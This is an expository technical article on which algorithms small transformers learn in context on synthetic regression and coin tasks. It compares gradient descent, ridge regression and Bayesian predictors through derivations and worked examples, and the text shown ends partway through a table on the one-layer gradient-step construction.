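# Which algorithms transformers learn in context, and how the choice of training tasks shapes the findings

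## In-context learning and the experiments used to study it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt its predictions to examples in its input while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Most people encounter it in large language models, which continue a text one word or word fragment at a time. Almost all of these models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Since 2022, researchers have also studied in-context learning in much smaller transformers trained from scratch on artificial problems. Because they know the rule behind every example, they can investigate which algorithm turns the examples into a prediction. The main candidates are gradient descent, faster numerical solvers and Bayesian estimation. However, their choice of problems also largely determines what a good answer looks like, so a result that seems to describe transformers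 in general may only reflect the problems used.

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a language model continues with "dog". The prompt contains no instruction to translate, so only the two completed pairs indicate the task. If those pairs were "maison → 6, chat → 4", the right continuation after "chien →" would be 5, the number of letters, and the same network would have to produce it with the same weights.

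The examples in a prompt can also be numbers. In the prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 5 →", if the rule is to multiply by a fixed number w, the two pairs show that w is 3, so the answer is 15. The hidden rule behind a prompt, such as "multiply by 3" or "translate into English", is called the prompt's *task*.

During training, an optimizer compares the network's predictions with the right answers over many sequences and changes the weights a little each time. When someone later types in the French words, only the network's temporary internal values change, not its weights, and those values don't carry over to the next, separate prompt. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of learning from slow parameter updates to a fast computation inside the network.

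The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3. They described training as an outer loop and adaptation within a single prompt as an inner loop, and used the term for the inner loop. GPT-3 typically received 10 to 100 examples in a prompt, while fine-tuning, the older method, updates the model's weights and usually requires thousands of labeled examples per task. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3's accuracy was 64.3% with an instruction alone and 71.2% with examples added. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognizes a pattern from its training. This is hard to determine for a model trained on a large part of the web, but much easier when the researcher generated all the training data.

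### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of *tokens*. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. In the numerical experiments, it is usually a short list of numbers. Some researchers give the input x and the label y separate tokens, while others combine each pair (x, y) into one.

For each position i in the sequence, the network keeps a vector hᵢ, often called the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each *layer* of the network adds to it. The prediction comes from the vector at the last position, after the last layer. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block works on each position separately.

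Attention multiplies the running vectors by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for every position. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j decides how much of the value vⱼ position i receives. In the standard version, *softmax attention*, the update is

hᵢ ← hᵢ + P Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,  with aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √m) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ·kᵣ / √m)

Here m is the number of entries in each key vector, P is another learned matrix, and both sums run over positions up to and including i, so the result at position i doesn't depend on later positions. The weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to one, so the result is a weighted average of the values. A layer usually has several of these units, called heads, in parallel and adds their outputs.

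*Linear attention* drops the exponentials and the division:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + P Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ) vⱼ

Linear attention omits the softmax, so the weights can be negative or large, and the output is a plain weighted sum. This makes it far easier to analyze, and many exact results hold only for this version. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) call the missing softmax their only departure from the standard layer. Even with only that difference, a result about linear attention needs a separate check before anyone applies it to an ordinary transformer.

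The feed-forward block computes hᵢ ← hᵢ + B σ(A hᵢ), where A and B are learned matrices and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry of its input separately. Layers run one after another, so the number of layers limits how many sequential steps of an iterative algorithm the network can carry out.

### Least squares, gradient steps and posteriors

Most of the experiments use linear tasks. Each input x is a list of d numbers, the task is a list w of d weights, and the label is y = w·x, sometimes with random noise added. The inputs from n examples form the rows of a table X, and their labels form a column y.

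*Least squares* chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². The solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

as long as the inverse exists. With fewer examples than weights it does not, because many choices of w fit the examples perfectly. The usual convention is then to take the shortest such w. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights, which changes the solution to (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy. In the prompt "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 5 →" there is only one weight, so Xᵀy is 1·3 + 2·6 = 15 and XᵀX is 1 + 4 = 5. Least squares gives ŵ = 3 and predicts 15. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 15/6 = 2.5 and predicts 12.5. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, points out why even this is a serious test for a network: the prediction is linear in the query, but the inverse makes it a nonlinear function of the examples. Fitting one fixed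 line will not do.

*Gradient descent* approaches the same minimum in small moves. With the loss L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² and a step size η, one step is

w′ = w − (η/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If gradient descent starts at w = 0, its first step gives w = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a query x is (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x). This is a sum of labels weighted by inner products, which is the same form as linear attention, and the gradient-descent construction uses this similarity. In the small prompt with η = 0.1, successive steps give weights of 0.75, 1.31, 1.73 and so on, approaching 3.

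"Gradient descent" refers to two different processes in this subject. The first trains the transformer by changing its millions of weights. The second is a process that researchers hypothesize may happen inside the trained transformer. It would improve w, a handful of temporary values that belong to a single prompt.

Bayesian estimation starts from a *prior*, the probabilities of the possible tasks before any example, and updates it to a *posterior*, the probabilities afterwards:

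p(w | examples) ∝ p(examples | w) · p(w)

Suppose w is either 3 or 2, with equal prior probability, and the labels carry Gaussian noise of variance 1. After the example "1 → 3", the posterior probability of w = 3 is 0.62, and after "2 → 6" it rises to 0.92. For the query 5, averaging the two possible answers (15 and 10), weighted by their posterior probabilities, gives a prediction of 14.6. If w instead has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², the posterior mean is the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ². The way the tasks are generated therefore determines the correct ridge penalty.

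### The experiment of Garg and colleagues

Garg and colleagues built an experiment from numerical prompts, and much of the later work varies their setup. For each prompt, they draw a new weight vector w of d = 20 numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. They draw the inputs xᵢ from a standard Gaussian too, and label each one with yᵢ = w·xᵢ, without noise. The prompt is the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, ending in a query input whose label is missing. This procedure of drawing first a task and then examples from it is the *data-generating process*.

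The network is a transformer of the same design as GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, but with only 9.5 million weights, and its output is a number instead of a word. Training asks for a prediction at every point in the sequence: y₁ from x₁ alone, y₂ from the first pair and x₂, and so on. The quantity to minimize is the average squared error over all these prefixes,

E [ 1/(k+1) · Σᵢ ( M(x₁, y₁, …, xᵢ, yᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) − yᵢ₊₁ )² ],  i = 0, …, k

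where M is the transformer and E stands for the average over random tasks and inputs. Because w is new each time, remembering earlier answers is of little use. The network can lower its error only by getting better at using the examples in front of it.

After training, Garg and colleagues tested the model on new weight vectors, scaling the error so that always answering zero scores 1. Least squares has an expected error of 1 − k/20 after k examples and reaches exactly 0 at 20, when there are as many equations as unknowns. The transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares, at 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Two simpler baselines did much worse. One predicts from the three nearest inputs in the prompt. The other estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, which equals one gradient step with η = 1; its expected error on these data is 21/k, or about 0.53 after 40 examples.

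The model could not have reached its accuracy by storing the training tasks and looking up the closest one. Training included about 32 million weight vectors, but these are sparse in 20-dimensional space. Garg and colleagues estimated the expected error of the best stored vector at around 0.2, hundreds of times the error the model reached at 40 examples.

They then trained separate models on other classes of functions:

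- Sparse linear functions, where only 3 of the 20 weights differ from zero. The model came close to the lasso, a variant of least squares that penalizes the absolute size of the weights and so drives many of them to zero. Like the lasso, it needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares.
- Decision trees of depth 4, which reach an answer through a chain of yes-or-no checks on single coordinates. The model beat both greedy tree-building and XGBoost, a popular program that combines many trees.
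- Small neural networks with one hidden layer. The model did about as well as a network of the same kind that gradient descent had fitted to the examples in the prompt.

The match with least squares is less informative about transformers than it looks, because the data-generating process largely determined which predictor the network approached. When the weights are Gaussian and the labels noiseless, least squares with the shortest-vector convention has the lowest average error any predictor can have, so training pushes any sufficiently flexible network toward it, transformer or not. When the tasks were sparse instead, the same design with the same training objective ended up near the lasso. That the network got there at all is still a real finding about transformers and their training, and nobody could have taken it for granted in 2022, but the experiment leaves open how it got there.

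### What "implements" can mean

Papers on this subject often state that a transformer "implements" some algorithm A. This can mean three different things, which require different evidence.

An *expressivity* claim is that some setting of the weights would make the transformer compute algorithm A. It can be proved without training a model, usually by writing down the weight matrices. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) prove this for a gradient step and for an update of a ridge solution, and add that such results cover what suffices to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. According to a theorem that Zhao states informally, transformers can approximate any continuous learning rule on a bounded range of prompts, including ridge regression and a few gradient steps. Because transformers can express nearly all the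 candidate algorithms, a proof of expressivity can't identify which one a trained transformer uses. Only a proof that a transformer of a certain size *cannot* compute A would rule A out.

The claim about *behavior* is that a trained model predicts as A does. Researchers test this by running A on the same prompts as the model and measuring how far apart the predictions are. Akyürek and colleagues use the average squared difference between the two predictions. This is stricter than comparing error curves, because two predictors can have the same average error and be wrong in different directions.

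Whether a transformer appears to match a particular method depends on the prompts used in the comparison. On "1 → 3, 2 → 6, 5 →", ridge regression with λ = 1 and a single gradient step with η = 1/3 both give 12.5. On "1 → 3, 1 → 3, 5 →", ridge regression gives 10 and the gradient step gives 5. A researcher who tested a transformer on only the first prompt could report a perfect match with either method. Noiseless prompts with plenty of examples are just as unhelpful, since every competent method is then close to the truth. Akyürek and colleagues therefore concentrate on prompts with fewer examples than weights, where several answers fit the data and the methods can differ. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, define equivalence as identical output for every set of examples and every query. No experiment can check them all,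 so in practice a claim about behavior holds for some stated range of prompts.

The strongest claim is about *mechanism*, that the trained model goes through the intermediate steps of A. Predictions alone cannot establish this, because algorithms with little in common internally can give nearly the same prediction. In the small prompt, twenty gradient steps with η = 0.1 give 14.95 and the least-squares formula gives 15, although gradient descent passes through a series of improving weights and the formula needs the inverse of XᵀX.

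Evidence about mechanism has to come from the running vectors. A common method is to train a *probe*, a small separate model, to recover some quantity, such as the current estimate of w, from the vectors at a given layer. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that later layers use it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) addresses this gap with a causal test, which changes the quantity inside the network and checks whether the output changes as A predicts.

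Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about what a component does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance (changing a component changes the output) from causal role (what the component computes). They cite experiments in which later parts of a network partly compensated for the removal of an attention head, so the change in the output reflected both the removal and the compensation. They advise stating in advance which operation a component should perform, then predicting which quantities a disturbance will alter and which it will leave unchanged. A probe result alone falls well short of this standard.

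Some authors distinguish what transformers can do from what trained transformers actually do. Von Oswald and colleagues state in one section heading that linear attention *can* emulate gradient descent, and in the next that trained transformers *do* mimic it. Others are less careful, and Shen and colleagues object to the inference that because some weights perform gradient descent, the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do too. The wording matters because the underlying question is still in dispute. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the theory of in-context learning as unsettled even for the simple function classes on which it works, and in one of the accounts it lists, the model runs no algorithm at all.

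### The steps of a study

Researchers first choose how to generate tasks and examples and, where the mathematics allows, derive the best possible predictor for that choice. They then choose candidate algorithms that the transformer might learn. Gradient descent was the first with a detailed construction showing how a transformer could implement it, and later candidates include solvers that reach the least-squares answer in fewer steps. The researchers train a transformer, run the candidates on the same prompts and compare the predictions. Many studies repeat the training with fewer distinct tasks or for longer, because a model trained on only a few tasks may memorize them. Some also probe the model's internal vectors and intervene on them. Another check is to change the kind of data, in training or only at test, and see which candidate still fits. Researchers also ask whether the findings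 hold for models that were not built to study least squares, such as language models and transformers that make predictions from tables of data.

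## Choosing the training tasks and deriving the best possible predictor

The data-generating process first draws a task w from a distribution p(w), then draws examples that depend on w. Garg and colleagues used labels without noise, but many later studies use yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is Gaussian noise with variance σ².

These two draws and the training loss determine the best possible predictor, which has a short formula for a few choices of p(w). *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) points out that this makes such models a controlled testbed, since researchers can compare the transformer with a known reference. It also means that researchers have often chosen training tasks for mathematical convenience.

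### The optimality proof

Let S be a prompt (some examples and a query x), y the missing label, and f(S) the network's prediction. Write m(S) = E[y | S] for the average label over all the tasks that could have produced this prompt, weighted by how probable the prompt makes them. For any fixed prompt,

E[(f(S) − y)² | S] = (f(S) − m(S))² + Var(y | S)

This follows from writing f − y as (f − m) + (m − y) and expanding the square. The cross term averages to zero because m is the mean of y given S. Of the two remaining terms, the variance of y given S does not depend on the network, and (f(S) − m(S))² is zero only when f(S) = m(S). Since this holds for every prompt, m has the lowest expected squared error of any predictor. In the linear case the noise averages to zero, so m(S) = ŵ·x, where ŵ = E[w | examples] is the posterior mean of the weights. The training loss adds up these errors over prompts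 of different lengths, and m minimizes the sum because it minimizes each error.

By the same equation, a model's expected loss exceeds the minimum by exactly its average squared distance from the Bayes predictor. So on prompts like those in training, the closer a model's loss is to the minimum, the more closely its predictions match the Bayes predictor's on average.

When the data are tokens, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the usual loss is the log loss, −log q(s), where q(s) is the probability it gives to the whole sequence s. The true probability of s is an average over tasks, p(s) = ∫ p(s | w) p(w) dw. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give a one-line proof for this case:

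E[−log q(s)] − E[−log p(s)] = KL(p ‖ q) ≥ 0

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and equals zero only when they are identical. The best possible network therefore reproduces p, and its next-token probabilities are

p(sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁) = ∫ p(sₜ | s₁…sₜ₋₁, w) p(w | s₁…sₜ₋₁) dw

This is the *posterior predictive distribution*, the average of the tasks' forecasts, weighted by each task's posterior probability. Ortega, Wang and colleagues worked out the connection between this kind of training and Bayesian prediction in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), a year before GPT-3. Designers of prior-data fitted networks, which make predictions from tables, now rely on that connection.

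Neither proof assumes that the network is a transformer, so the theory applies equally to LSTMs, an older, recurrent type of network. Genewein and colleagues trained both types on coin flips.

The proofs concern an ideal network, and a real one can fall short of it. Its architecture may be too small to express the Bayes predictor, or the optimizer may not find the best weights the architecture allows. There may also be too little training data for the average loss on it to approximate the expected loss. Most of these studies, including that of Aswadi and colleagues, avoid a shortage of data by generating new sequences at every training step. They sometimes use a finite list of tasks, and that list is then the prior in the proof. Finally, the expected loss covers only prompts that the training process can produce, so the network could give any answer to other prompts without raising its loss.

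### Three cases with a formula

**Gaussian weights.** Suppose each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of w is proportional to

exp( −(1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² − (1/2τ²) ‖w‖² )

The exponent is quadratic in w, so the posterior is also Gaussian, and its mean is the point where the density peaks. Finding the peak means minimizing Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

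ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy,  λ = σ²/τ²

This is ridge regression. As the noise goes to zero, it becomes least squares, choosing the shortest weight vector when several fit the data equally well, which is the best predictor in the experiment of Garg and colleagues. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used eight weights with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.25, so the best ridge penalty is 0.25.

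**A finite list of weights.** Raventós and colleagues wanted to limit the number of training tasks, so they drew a list w⁽¹⁾, …, w⁽ᴺ⁾ once and picked from it for every prompt. The integral over tasks becomes a sum:

ŵ = Σᵢ πᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾,  πᵢ ∝ exp( −(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)² )

The estimate ŵ is an average of the listed vectors, each weighted in proportion to the likelihood of the labels under it. Before any examples, all the vectors have equal weight. With many examples, nearly all the weight goes to one vector. If the true vector is not on the list and the inputs are standard Gaussian, that one is the listed vector closest to the true vector, and more examples do not reduce the remaining error.

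Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) define the two cases more generally in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The *memorizing predictor* is the Bayes predictor whose prior covers only the training tasks, and the *generalizing predictor* is the Bayes predictor whose prior is the full distribution those tasks were drawn from. For Gaussian linear tasks, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues call the memorizing predictor dMMSE (discrete minimum mean squared error).

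**Coins, urns and Markov chains.** Suppose a coin has an unknown probability θ of heads, with a prior density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹, known as a Beta distribution. After h heads and t tails, the posterior is proportional to θᵃ⁺ʰ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ᵗ⁻¹. It has the same form, and its mean is

P(next flip is heads) = (h + a) / (h + t + a + b)

The numbers a and b act like counts of flips made before the prompt began, so statisticians call them pseudo-counts. With a uniform prior, both equal 1. Aswadi and colleagues use a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros. The formula gives a probability of 6/34, or 0.18, that the next flip is a one, slightly above the raw frequency of 0.16.

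An urn with V colors works the same way. The Beta distribution becomes a Dirichlet distribution, and the probability that the next ball has color v is (n_v + α)/(n + αV), where n_v is the number of balls of color v so far, n is the total and α is the pseudo-count. In a Markov chain, the next token depends on the current one. If each row of the transition table has its own Dirichlet prior, the same formula applies to each row, so the probability of moving from a to b is (N_ab + α)/(N_a + αV), where N_ab counts the moves from a to b and N_a counts all moves out of a.

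After the sequence A B A B A, with α = 1, the urn formula gives B a probability of 3/7, about 0.43, because B has appeared less often than A. The Markov formula gives it 3/4, because B has followed A both times. Each answer is optimal when the data come from the process its formula assumes.

The best predictor can also be derived when the training tasks come from a finite list. If there are two equally likely coins, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, then after one head the predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 0.68, close to the 0.67 from a uniform prior. After five heads in a row, it is 0.80, compared with 0.86 from the uniform prior.

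### A prompt with one example

A single weight is enough to show the difference between the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Suppose there is one example with input x = 1 and label y = 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. With a standard normal prior, ridge regression estimates the weight at 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

If the prior is instead the list {−1, 0.5}, with equal probabilities, the squared errors of the two candidates are 4 and 0.25. Dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 8 and 0.5, so the likelihoods are in the ratio e⁻⁸ to e⁻⁰·⁵. The candidate 0.5 then has 99.94% of the posterior probability, and the estimate is 0.499. If the label is −1, the squared errors are 0 and 2.25, the candidate −1 has 98.9% of the posterior probability, and the estimate is −0.98.

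| Prompt | Generalizing predictor (ridge) | Memorizing predictor, list {−1, 0.5} |
|---|---|---|
| no example | 0 | −0.25 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 0.8 | 0.499 |
| x = 1, y = 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| x = 1, y = −1 | −0.8 | −0.98 |

As y varies, the ridge estimate follows the straight line 0.8y, while the memorizing estimate follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 0.5. If the true weight is −1, the memorizing estimate is already closer to it than the ridge estimate after one example. If the true weight is 1, the memorizing estimate can never rise above 0.5, however long the prompt. Near y = 0.61 both estimates are about 0.49, so a prompt with that label could not distinguish the two predictors.

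### What the usual assumptions leave out

Most of the linear experiments share a set of assumptions, each of which simplifies some calculation and removes some situation from the test.

| Assumption | What it makes easy to compute | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian inputs | Average error curves for the candidate algorithms | Whether the model still works on inputs with outliers, or on only a few distinct values |
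| Equal variance in all directions | A ridge formula with one number as its penalty | Whether the model can treat directions differently, and how it copes when some directions hardly vary |
| Known, constant noise | A single correct penalty for every prompt | Whether the model can judge from the examples how noisy they are |
| Fresh tasks for every prompt | A smooth prior, with ridge regression as the optimum | Whether the model would memorize a limited set of tasks |
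| Examples in any order | A posterior that depends only on sums or counts | Tasks that change partway through the prompt, and sensitivity to order |

Ridge regression is optimal whatever the distribution of the inputs, because that distribution is the same for every task and so cancels out of the posterior. But the transformer was trained only on Gaussian inputs. It could have learned a shortcut that works only for them, and testing it on more Gaussian inputs wouldn't reveal this.

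Equal variance can also hide differences between algorithms. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, XᵀX is close to a multiple of the identity matrix in a long prompt. Gradient descent then needs very few steps, so it is hard to distinguish from a faster solver.

By de Finetti's theorem, which Aswadi and colleagues use, an infinite sequence has the same probability in every order exactly when the two draws could generate it, first drawing a hidden distribution and then sampling from it independently. Markov chains need a weaker condition, that the probability depends only on the starting state and the number of each kind of transition. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) covers sources that violate these conditions because their statistics change abruptly within a sequence. The optimality proof still holds for them, but the predictor also has to infer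 where the changes happened. According to the paper, the posterior over tasks often can't be derived in closed form.

### How closely trained transformers match

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024) ran the widest test of the theory in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*. They trained transformers, usually with 12 layers, on about ten families of functions and on mixtures of them. Besides comparing errors, they recovered the weights w that a model was implicitly using by giving it the same examples with many different queries and solving for the w that would explain its answers.

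The match was closest for Gaussian weights, both in ordinary linear regression and in a version where the prior variance of the weights differed greatly between directions. The recovered weights were almost identical to the posterior mean at every prompt length. Changing the order of the examples barely affected the errors in ordinary regression.

Several nonlinear families reduce to linear regression on fixed functions of the input. In a Fourier series, for example, the label is a weighted sum of sines and cosines, so the Bayes predictor is least squares on those sines and cosines. The transformers did well on these families, but sometimes only at a larger size. On Haar wavelets, a family of step-shaped functions, the standard model had an error of 0.18 after 32 examples, while a 24-layer model reached 0.07, the same as the Bayes predictor.

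Panwar and colleagues used another family of functions to test whether a model still used its prior when the prior was wrong. In training, the labels were weighted sums of the same 20 products of two inputs, chosen from 210 possible products. When tested on functions built from 20 entirely different products, the model still fitted the 20 from training. This predicts the new functions poorly, but the Bayes predictor for the training data would do the same.

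**Mixtures.** Suppose each prompt comes from family 1 with probability α₁ and from family 2 with probability α₂. The Bayes predictor for the mixture is

m(S) = β₁ m₁(S) + β₂ m₂(S),  βᵢ = αᵢ pᵢ(S) / (α₁ p₁(S) + α₂ p₂(S))

where mᵢ is the Bayes predictor for family i alone and pᵢ(S) is the probability of the prompt under that family. Panwar and colleagues tested this on a mixture with an exact solution. There were ten weights. The first was always +3 in one family and always −3 in the other, and the rest were standard Gaussian. On an empty prompt the transformer's implied first weight was about 0, and it moved to +3 or −3 as examples arrived. When they made the first family twice as common, it started at 1, which is ⅔·3 − ⅓·3. They also built prompts in which the first input was always zero, so that the examples gave no information about the family. The first weight then stayed at its starting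 value however many examples the model received.

The model matched these precise predictions. Panwar and colleagues conclude that a transformer doesn't need to recognize the task first and then solve it, since the formula does both at once. This is right as a claim about behavior, but it doesn't settle the mechanism. A network could well compute β₁, β₂ and the two separate answers in different places and then combine them, and its predictions would look the same.

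**Where a preference for simplicity comes from.** Neural networks are known to favor simple functions, and Panwar and colleagues tested whether in-context learning adds such a bias. They trained one model on Fourier series that all used frequencies up to 10. Given only two examples, it did not favor low frequencies. They trained another on a mixture in which the highest frequency varied from 1 to 10, which made low frequencies more common, and this model did favor low frequencies in short prompts. A model trained on the reversed mixture, with frequencies up to 5, favored high ones. They conclude that transformers add no bias of their own. The behavior of the finished models fits this conclusion, but the reversed mixture took much longer to learn, and with frequencies up to 10 the model did not learn it at all. So the architecture or the optimizer does seem to have a bias that affects which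 predictors training can reach.

**Sparse weights and signs.** For some families, Panwar and colleagues could not calculate the posterior mean, so they compared the transformer with strong conventional methods instead. With sparse weights (3 of 20 not zero), it again came close to the lasso, as it had for Garg and colleagues. With weights that were all +1 or −1, it came close to a method that minimizes the largest weight. They left open whether those methods are near the posterior mean, but with noiseless labels they are not. For continuous inputs, two of the roughly one million vectors of 20 signs practically never produce exactly the same label. In exact arithmetic, a single example therefore identifies w, and the Bayes predictor makes no errors after it. For sparse weights, four examples are needed, because any three positions can be made to fit three examples but only the right ones also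 fit a fourth. The transformer's recovered weights began to look like signs, or to show the sparse pattern, only after about ten examples, so on these families it learned a good practical method but stayed far from the optimum.

Panwar and colleagues also ran a numerical sampler on a smaller sign problem, with eight weights. The transformer agreed with the sampler and did slightly better in some instances. No predictor can beat the true posterior mean on average, so the sampler's estimate of it was probably inexact. They too attribute the difference to the sampler's approximations.

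**Outright departures.** In some experiments the trained model was plainly not the Bayes predictor:

- On random Fourier features, a family of cosines with random directions, the model did well with 1 or 4 inputs. With 10 inputs it stopped improving after about 15 examples and was much worse than the Bayes predictor.
- On an equal mixture of ordinary and sparse regression, the model used least squares for both. The labels from ordinary regression had a variance of 20 and those from sparse regression only 3, so ordinary prompts dominated the loss. The model learned both families once Panwar and colleagues gave the labels equal variance, or drew 87% of the prompts from the sparse family. Without a curriculum (starting with smaller problems), the model with 87% sparse prompts still used least squares at 500,000 steps and had learned both by 800,000.
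- When the training tasks came from a finite list of intermediate length, from 2⁷ to 2¹¹ tasks, the final model matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing predictor.

The network failed on the mixture only because the optimization fell short. The Bayes predictor for those data would have handled both families, and later runs showed that the network had the capacity to do so too. Changing the scale of the labels was enough to fix the problem.

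Panwar and colleagues tested a model trained on a mixture of tasks, some with Gaussian weights and others with weights of +1 or −1. When they scaled down the labels of the ±1 tasks, the model fell back on least squares. This was probably the correct response, though they suspected that the model was not robust to unfamiliar prompts. Scaling the labels turns weights of ±1 into weights of about ±0.22, which no vector of +1s and −1s can reproduce. The posterior probability then goes entirely to the Gaussian family, for which least squares is the right predictor.

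Limited capacity may also explain why some transformers look like gradient descent when Bayesian prediction would be better. An earlier version of the paper, *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023), proposes that gradient descent is the best approximation to the Bayes predictor that a small transformer can implement. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Gradient descent approaches the optimum on linear problems, and Akyürek and colleagues saw larger models move toward the Bayesian answer. If the hypothesis is correct, "gradient descent" and "Bayesian" need not be competing descriptions.

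### Naming the prior

Raventós and colleagues put "non-Bayesian" in their paper's title because their transformers, when trained on a long enough finite list of tasks, predicted like ridge regression rather than the memorizing predictor. But ridge regression is also a Bayes predictor, with a Gaussian prior, so whether a model is Bayesian depends on which prior is meant. Their models were non-Bayesian with respect to the list and close to Bayesian with respect to the distribution the tasks were drawn from, a qualification they make in their section headings. The same would be true of a model that trained on the list {−1, 0.5} and estimates 0.8 in the one-example prompt.

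The claim is too easy to satisfy if researchers choose the prior after seeing the model's predictions. Suppose the model estimates 0.5 for the prompt x = 1, y = 1. This nearly matches the memorizing predictor's 0.499, but it also exactly matches ridge regression with a prior variance of 0.25 instead of 1 for the weight. Any estimate between 0 and 1 is the posterior mean for some Gaussian prior. Changing the label to y = −1 distinguishes the two explanations, because the narrower Gaussian gives −0.5 and the memorizing predictor gives −0.98, but researchers with enough freedom in choosing the prior could fit that answer too. The claim can be tested if they fix the prior in advance, normally as the distribution they used for training, and then compare predictions over many prompts.

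Even many prompts may not reveal what a model has inferred about the weights if it outputs only a single number. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two weights and one observation, with inputs (1, 1) and label 1. Under a Gaussian prior, both weights are probably near 0.5. Under a "spike-and-slab" prior, which favors weights at or near zero, it is more likely that one weight is near 1 and the other near 0. The posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so both priors lead to a prediction of 0 for the query (1, −1), although under the spike-and-slab prior the true answer is probably well above or well below 0. Training with squared error does not reward the model for outputting anything that distinguishes the two cases.

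The prior also limits what a prompt can do. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins with uniformly random biases, then searched for a short prefix that would adapt them to a new task. A prefix can adapt them to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, because suitable flips concentrate the posterior near that bias. No sequence of flips can adapt them to an equal mixture of a 20% coin and an 80% coin, because the mixture needs a posterior with two peaks and updating a uniform prior on flips gives only one. Prefixes made of tuned vectors that correspond to no real token also failed on the mixture, but fine-tuning the network's weights worked.

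## Gradient descent as the candidate algorithm

Linear attention and a gradient step from zero both add up terms weighted by inner products, and von Oswald and colleagues constructed weight matrices that make the two sums identical. Their construction needs only one layer per gradient step, while that of Akyürek and colleagues needs several in sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained models to see whether an optimizer would find those weights.

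### One layer as one step

Each example is a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ). The query is the token (x, 0), with a zero in the slot for the missing label. The weight matrices do three things:

- The query and key matrices keep x and delete y, so the match between the query and example i is xᵢ·x.
- The value matrix deletes x and reverses the sign of y, so the value of example i is (0, −yᵢ).
- The output matrix P multiplies the result by η/n.

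The layer adds its output to the token, so the query becomes

(x, 0) + (η/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ·x)(0, −yᵢ) = (x, −(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x))

The label slot now contains the prediction of one gradient step with the sign reversed, and a final multiplication by −1 gives the answer.

For example, a prompt might have inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), labels 1 and 2, and the query (1, 1). The step size is 0.2 per example, so η = 0.4 in the formula, which divides by n = 2. Gradient descent computes Σ yᵢxᵢ = 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 2) = (1, 4). The new weights are (0.2, 0.8), and the prediction is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0. The attention layer gets the same prediction without computing the weights. It takes the inner products of the query with the two inputs, which are 1 and 2, and multiplies them by the labels. It then adds the results, 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, and scales the sum by 0.2 to get 1.0.

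The weights (1, 1) fit both examples, so the right answer is 2, and one step gets only halfway there. More layers help because each layer also updates the example tokens, replacing each label yⱼ with the residual yⱼ − w·xⱼ, the error left by the current weights. A second layer with the same matrices then takes a gradient step on these residuals, which is the same as the second step of gradient descent.

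| Layers | Label slots of the examples | Label slot of the query | Equivalent weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.4 | −1.0 | (0.2, 0.8) | 1.0 |
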